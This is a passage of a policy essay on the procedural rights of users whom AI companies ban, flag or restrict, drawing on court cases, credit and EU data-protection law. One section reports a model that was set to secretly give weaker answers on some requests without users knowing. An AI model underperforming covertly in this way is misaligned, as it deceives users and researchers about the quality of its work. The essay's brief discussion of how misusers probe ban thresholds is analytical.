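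Defenders of scoring can also argue that a mild, reversible restriction isn't a punishment. People already accept many rules based on generalisations, and *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) gives the example of landlords who refuse all pets. Jorgensen, in *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that the amount of evidence needed may depend on how bad a mistake would be. Punishment needs more evidence than a mild restriction, and Sabera argues in *Beyond “Fairness”* that punishing people on predictions conflicts with negative retributivism, the view that the state may punish only the guilty, and no more than they deserve.

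Permanently banning a user for "cyber abuse" blames them for something, unlike giving them more cautious answers for a week. This is a further reason to require a specific violation before a ban. A restriction is reversible in practice only if the user knows about it and somebody is willing to reconsider it.

The strength of the objection therefore depends on what the company claims when it flags a user. If it claims that the user broke a rule, it can't establish that from other people's conduct, and the user should be able to see the message in question and dispute it. If it claims that the user means harm now, it has to generalise about what people who write such things usually intend, and the user may be the only person who can supply the missing context.

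The probability is part of what a forecast claims. As Chiao points out, a court deciding on bail needs to know whether the defendant is at elevated risk of fleeing, not whether he will flee. Statistics are plainly relevant to that. But a user can't refute a forecast by proving his innocence, since it doesn't accuse him of doing anything. He can only argue that the company has its facts wrong or has compared him with the wrong people. This is another reason to use forecasts only for mild restrictions that expire, unless someone may be in danger.

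### How much procedure a decision needs

American courts have a standard way of deciding how carefully the government must treat someone before it takes something away. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after officials decided that he was no longer disabled, and he argued that they should have given him a hearing first. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court ruled against him, but it listed three things to weigh in such cases:

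- the private interest at stake
- the risk of error under the current procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Roughly, an extra safeguard is worthwhile if

reduction in the chance of error × harm from an error > cost of the safeguard per case

The Court didn't write this as a formula, and some harms, such as the humiliation of a false accusation, are hard to measure.

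Suppose a company is about to ban 1,000 accounts for hacking, and 50 of the bans would be wrong. It pauses the accounts instead and asks each user for an explanation, and the replies let reviewers clear half of the innocent users. Reading 1,000 replies at 20 minutes each takes about 333 hours, or 13 hours for each innocent user cleared. That is reasonable if a ban would have made those users lose their work. It would be too much time to prevent a week of slightly worse answers, for which a notice and a simple way to object afterwards would be enough.

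Although Eldridge lost, officials had told him their reasons and let him reply in writing before they stopped the payments. The Supreme Court thought written evidence was enough because the dispute was mostly medical and doctors' reports could settle it. It contrasted this with welfare cases, which often depend on whether officials believe somebody. In a dispute over an AI account, documents can usually show whether the user has permission to test a server. If the dispute is about why the user asked for attack code, a reviewer may need to question them.

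### Secret scores and secret lists

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis for eluding police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge considered a COMPAS score that put Loomis at high risk of committing new crimes, according to The Conversation's *We use big data to sentence criminals* (2017). Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the score because its seller kept the formula secret, and that the score described groups rather than him.

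The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the facts about him that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required a written warning about the tool's secrecy and weaknesses. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

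Checking the facts is valuable because a mistake in someone's criminal record can produce a wrong score. But the facts can all be right and the score still misleading because of how the formula weighs them, and Loomis had no way to show that. The warning doesn't help a judge much either, since the judge can't tell from it how far to discount the score. Most banned AI users know even less than Loomis did, because they don't see the facts that went into their scores.

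*Latif v. Holder* (2014) is closer to a flagged user's situation, because it concerned a forecast based on secret evidence. Thirteen American citizens and permanent residents couldn't board flights, and when they complained, the government refused to confirm or deny that they were on its no-fly list.

A federal court in Oregon applied the *Mathews* test and found the procedure unconstitutional. Officials needed only a reasonable suspicion to list someone, and a traveller who didn't know what the officials suspected couldn't correct their evidence. The court ordered the government to tell the travellers whether they were on the list and to give reasons they could answer, as far as national security allowed. It suggested unclassified summaries, or disclosure to lawyers with a security clearance. The government then told seven of the 13 travellers that they weren't on the list. In *Kashem v.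 Barr* (2019), an appeals court accepted the revised procedure, although the government still withheld some of its reasons.

An AI company worried about helping criminals hardly needs more secrecy than a government trying to keep terrorists off aeroplanes. If the government can tell people that they are on a no-fly list and summarise some of the reasons, the company can usually do the same for users it scores as high-risk.

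### When constitutional limits could apply

None of these rulings binds OpenAI or Anthropic when they close an account. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits governments, and a private company can normally turn away a customer without a hearing. A banned user has only the rights in their contract and in ordinary legislation.

If a company refers a user to the police, the police still have to respect constitutional limits when they search a home or arrest someone. The company usually remains a private party if it decides on its own what to look for. But if officials direct or strongly encourage it to search users' messages, an American court may treat it as an agent of the government. This is likely one reason US law requires online services to report the child abuse images they find but doesn't require them to look for any.

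If an American legislature adopted a reporting rule like the one British Columbia's premier wants, the rule would be easier to defend in court if it required companies to report threats their reviewers had already found than if it required them to monitor every conversation.

Officials can also pressure a company without passing a law. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that they may not coerce private companies into punishing people for their speech. If a company bans a user after officials threaten it, the user might therefore have a claim against the officials, though it would be hard to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users blamed government pressure for the removal of their posts, but the Court found that they hadn't shown a sufficient link.

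### Credit and data protection law

Some laws require private companies to explain how they judge people. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an applicant must normally notify them within 30 days and either give the specific main reasons or tell them how to get those reasons. The lender can't simply say the applicant's score was too low. If it relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors, which the agency normally has 30 days to investigate.

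These laws don't cover a chatbot company's own assessment of its users, though they might if the company supplied its scores to lenders or employers. They are still a useful model for its notices to users. The researcher who studied his own television was given only the reason "Cyber Abuse". If the reason given were "repeated requests for working attack code, with no verified authorisation", a penetration tester would know to reply with proof of authorisation.

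The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies to AI companies that handle Europeans' data. Article 22 restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

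Whether Article 22 covers a ban depends partly on how much the user loses. Losing a free chatbot may not be significant enough, but a programmer who earns a living with a coding agent has a good argument that losing it is. It also depends on whether a human really made the decision. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam found that Uber had closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud with little more than symbolic human involvement, so Article 22 applied.

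Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a loan applicant whom a lender had turned down because of a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned a score passed from one company to another, but the Court's reasoning would also count against an AI company whose reviewers nearly always follow the score.

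In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer had a right to learn, in understandable terms, which personal data had been used to produce the result and how. Handing over a complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that considers any of this information a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

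An explanation of that kind could be very useful to someone flagged for security work. A teacher, for instance, might learn that proof of employment would have kept the account open.

Many people want a human involved for reasons that have little to do with the law. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 people in the United States about decisions on medical insurance, hiring, prison sentences or mortgages. Participants preferred human decisions to automated ones in three of the four cases, often because they thought a human could understand the context. These preferences show what people find acceptable, but they aren't evidence that humans judge more accurately. Research comparing experts with formulas gives little reason to expect a human reviewer to be more accurate without new information, so the right to give one's side matters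 at least as much as the right to a human reviewer.

### The Digital Services Act and chatbots

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store material that users provide, to give reasons when they suspend or close a user's account over that material. They must state the facts they relied on, the rule they applied, whether they used automation and how the user can challenge the decision.

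An online platform, which also spreads users' material to the public, has further duties. It must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and it can't rely on automated systems alone to answer them. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified independent body, but that body's decision doesn't bind the platform.

It isn't clear which parts of a chatbot these duties cover. The rules on complaints suit a public catalogue of user-built chatbots much better than a private conversation, which doesn't spread anything to the public. Anthropic treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as falling under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers more, including ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface. OpenAI lets users challenge "certain moderation decisions" under the act's complaint procedure, but doesn't specify which.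 It also counts warnings as suspensions in its figures, so the totals don't show how many people lost access.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* reports that it did so because ChatGPT answers users' questions partly by searching the web. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* puts the average for ChatGPT search at 185.6 million in the six months to September.

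Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. Nobody knows yet whether the Commission will designate the chat function separately. They think the chat function might count as a system related to the search engine, in which case OpenAI would have to assess the risks it creates. The new duties begin in January 2027 and include independent audits and data access for approved researchers.

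The designation won't by itself give a banned user reasons or an appeal, because the duties to provide them apply to hosting services and online platforms, not to search engines. It may help indirectly, because researchers could ask OpenAI for the data needed to study wrongful bans if they can persuade regulators that such bans threaten freedom of expression on a large scale.

### Europe's ban on predicting crime from profiling

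Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on the person's character traits. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

According to the European Commission's guidelines, published the same month, this ban can apply to a private company that acts on behalf of the police or has to predict particular crimes to meet a legal obligation. It generally doesn't apply to a company that profiles customers in its ordinary business to protect its own interests. The guidelines aren't binding, and the courts ultimately decide how to interpret the ban.

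Ordinary scoring for spam or hacking therefore probably falls outside the ban. A system that predicts violence so that the company can report users to the police comes closer to it, especially if a government makes such predictions compulsory. Even then, a user's message about a planned attack would be an objective fact that a reviewer could assess, whereas the user's age, mood and the time of night he writes would not be enough.

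OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) similarly bar customers from using the company's services to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on personal traits or profiling. Customers also may not automate decisions with serious effects on people in areas such as employment and credit without human review. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect anyone. That wording is broad enough to let the company act on a forecast about a user who has broken no rule.

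The two positions may be consistent, because OpenAI mostly judges its users by what they write, and trained staff assess accounts flagged for violence. But OpenAI could remove the doubt by publicly holding its own bans to the standard it sets for its customers.

### The notices and appeals that users get

OpenAI says that the notice it sends when it closes an account gives the reason. For some violations, it first sends a warning and gives the user time to correct the problem. Users can challenge a warning, suspension or closure through a link in the email, and those challenging a warning or closure can explain why they think it is a mistake. In its general account of moderation, however, OpenAI says only that it "may notify you with details and reasons" and "may reassess" a decision. It also warns that misusing the complaints process can lead to further action, which could discourage an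 innocent user from appealing a second time.

In *Safeguards warnings and appeal*, Anthropic lists general grounds for bans but doesn't promise to tell a user which message or action led to the decision. Banned users can log in to reach the appeal form, and a member of an organisation whose account is on hold can ask for a review. Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than usual.

Anthropic also lets banned users download their data, though it may restrict this depending on the violation. Other companies should do the same, because someone who loses the service but keeps months of work loses less, which reduces the private interest at stake under the *Mathews* test.

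The table compares the legal standards with what the two companies' general help pages offer. European users may have further rights.

| | Reasons | Who considers a challenge | Deadline for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Specific main reasons | The credit agency, if its report was wrong | Normally 30 days |
| Digital Services Act, online platforms | Facts and the rule applied | Staff, then an independent body | "Timely"; the independent body normally has 90 days |
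| OpenAI | In the notice of a closure | OpenAI | None given |
| Anthropic | General grounds for bans | Anthropic | None given |

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a real appeal, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. But users don't get to see the evidence against them, and nobody outside the company reviews their appeal. OpenAI writes that it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", which is poor wording because a review should look for mistakes.

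### Anthropic's hidden limits

Neither procedure helps when a company restricts someone silently, as OpenAI did when it moved flagged coding users to an older model. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it planned to make the model less effective at helping people develop advanced AI models. Anthropic wrote in its technical report that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user", as quoted in Willison (2026), *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Its safeguards for hacking and biology, by contrast, openly passed requests to a different model.

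The hidden safeguards depended on the request rather than on a score for the user. Anthropic could rewrite the user's instructions, adjust the model's internal activations or make small changes to its weights. The user would still get an answer from Fable 5, but it would be worse.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The effect on those organisations could be large. If all the affected requests came from 0.1 per cent of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would be degrading 30 per cent of their requests.

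The company feared speeding up rivals who were willing to break its terms, and rivals can try to get round a restriction they can see. But an academic testing Fable 5 might also have triggered the safeguards and unknowingly published results about a deliberately weakened model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called a model that secretly becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned".

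Anthropic gave way the day after the launch and announced that it would openly pass such requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The restriction remained, but users could now see it, so they could complain or go elsewhere.

The value of notice was already apparent from Fable 5's other safeguards. A writer for *Understanding AI* asked the model "What is protein?" and saw that the question had triggered a switch to a weaker model. A day or so later, the same question got a normal answer. If Anthropic had hidden the switch, the writer would have seen only a slightly worse answer to an easy question, and nobody would have had a reason to report the error.

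### Whether reasons help people evade detection

Companies reasonably worry that misusers will learn from the reasons they receive. How much they learn depends on what the company reveals. Naming the rule tells a banned swindler little, because he already knows he was caught and usually knows which rule he broke. An innocent user may not know what the company suspects, so naming the rule helps innocent users more than it helps most misusers.

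Disclosing exact thresholds and weights would help intruders more than legitimate users. An intruder who knew that a seventh request would trigger a ban could stop at six, but a penetration tester doesn't need that information.

Keeping the scoring rule secret also protects less than it seems to. An organised attacker can open 20 accounts, change one thing in each and see which ones stay open. An innocent user with a single account can't run that test, so secrecy may leave them more confused than the attacker.

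For decades, American lenders have given reasons for rejecting applicants without making credit scores useless. That is weaker evidence than it looks that AI companies could do the same with bans, because paying off debts after a rejection makes a borrower a better risk, whereas a swindler who rewords his requests after a ban is just as dangerous as before.

A company sometimes has good reason to delay a notice. Someone who runs several scams from one account would learn from it which ones the company had detected. A notice could also alert accomplices, or someone the company has just reported to the police. American banks face a similar problem and are not allowed to tell customers that they have reported their transactions as suspicious. An AI company that delays a notice should record why, set a date for reconsidering the delay and have a senior reviewer approve any extension.

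For most bans, the company can name the rule, identify the conversation and ask for the evidence that would lead it to reverse the ban. The recruiter who says OpenAI banned him over candidates' résumés could have sent his job postings with his first appeal if he had known which messages led to the ban. Giving him these details would not have revealed how the classifier works. If the account's credentials may have been stolen, the company should confirm that it is writing to the real owner before sharing them.

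If even a summary would reveal too much, an independent reviewer could see the full evidence on the user's behalf. The security-cleared lawyers suggested in *Latif* would do this for travellers, and a court or regulator does it under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The reviewer would need the power to reverse a ban and a chance to question the user, but should see only the private conversations relevant to the decision.

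An outside body couldn't hear 398,000 appeals every six months, but it could review rejected appeals from people the company had accused of hacking or planning violence, where mistakes do the most harm. At two hours a case, a team of ten could decide about 4,000 of these in half a year. The company would probably have to pay for this, so the body should publish how often it rules against the company, and the company shouldn't be able to dismiss the body's members for those rulings.

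An outside reviewer would be especially useful when a company has acted on a forecast, because there may be no violation to show the user. The reviewer could at least check whether the facts about the user were correct, whether the company had tested the score on similar users, and whether the restriction ended when the company said it would.
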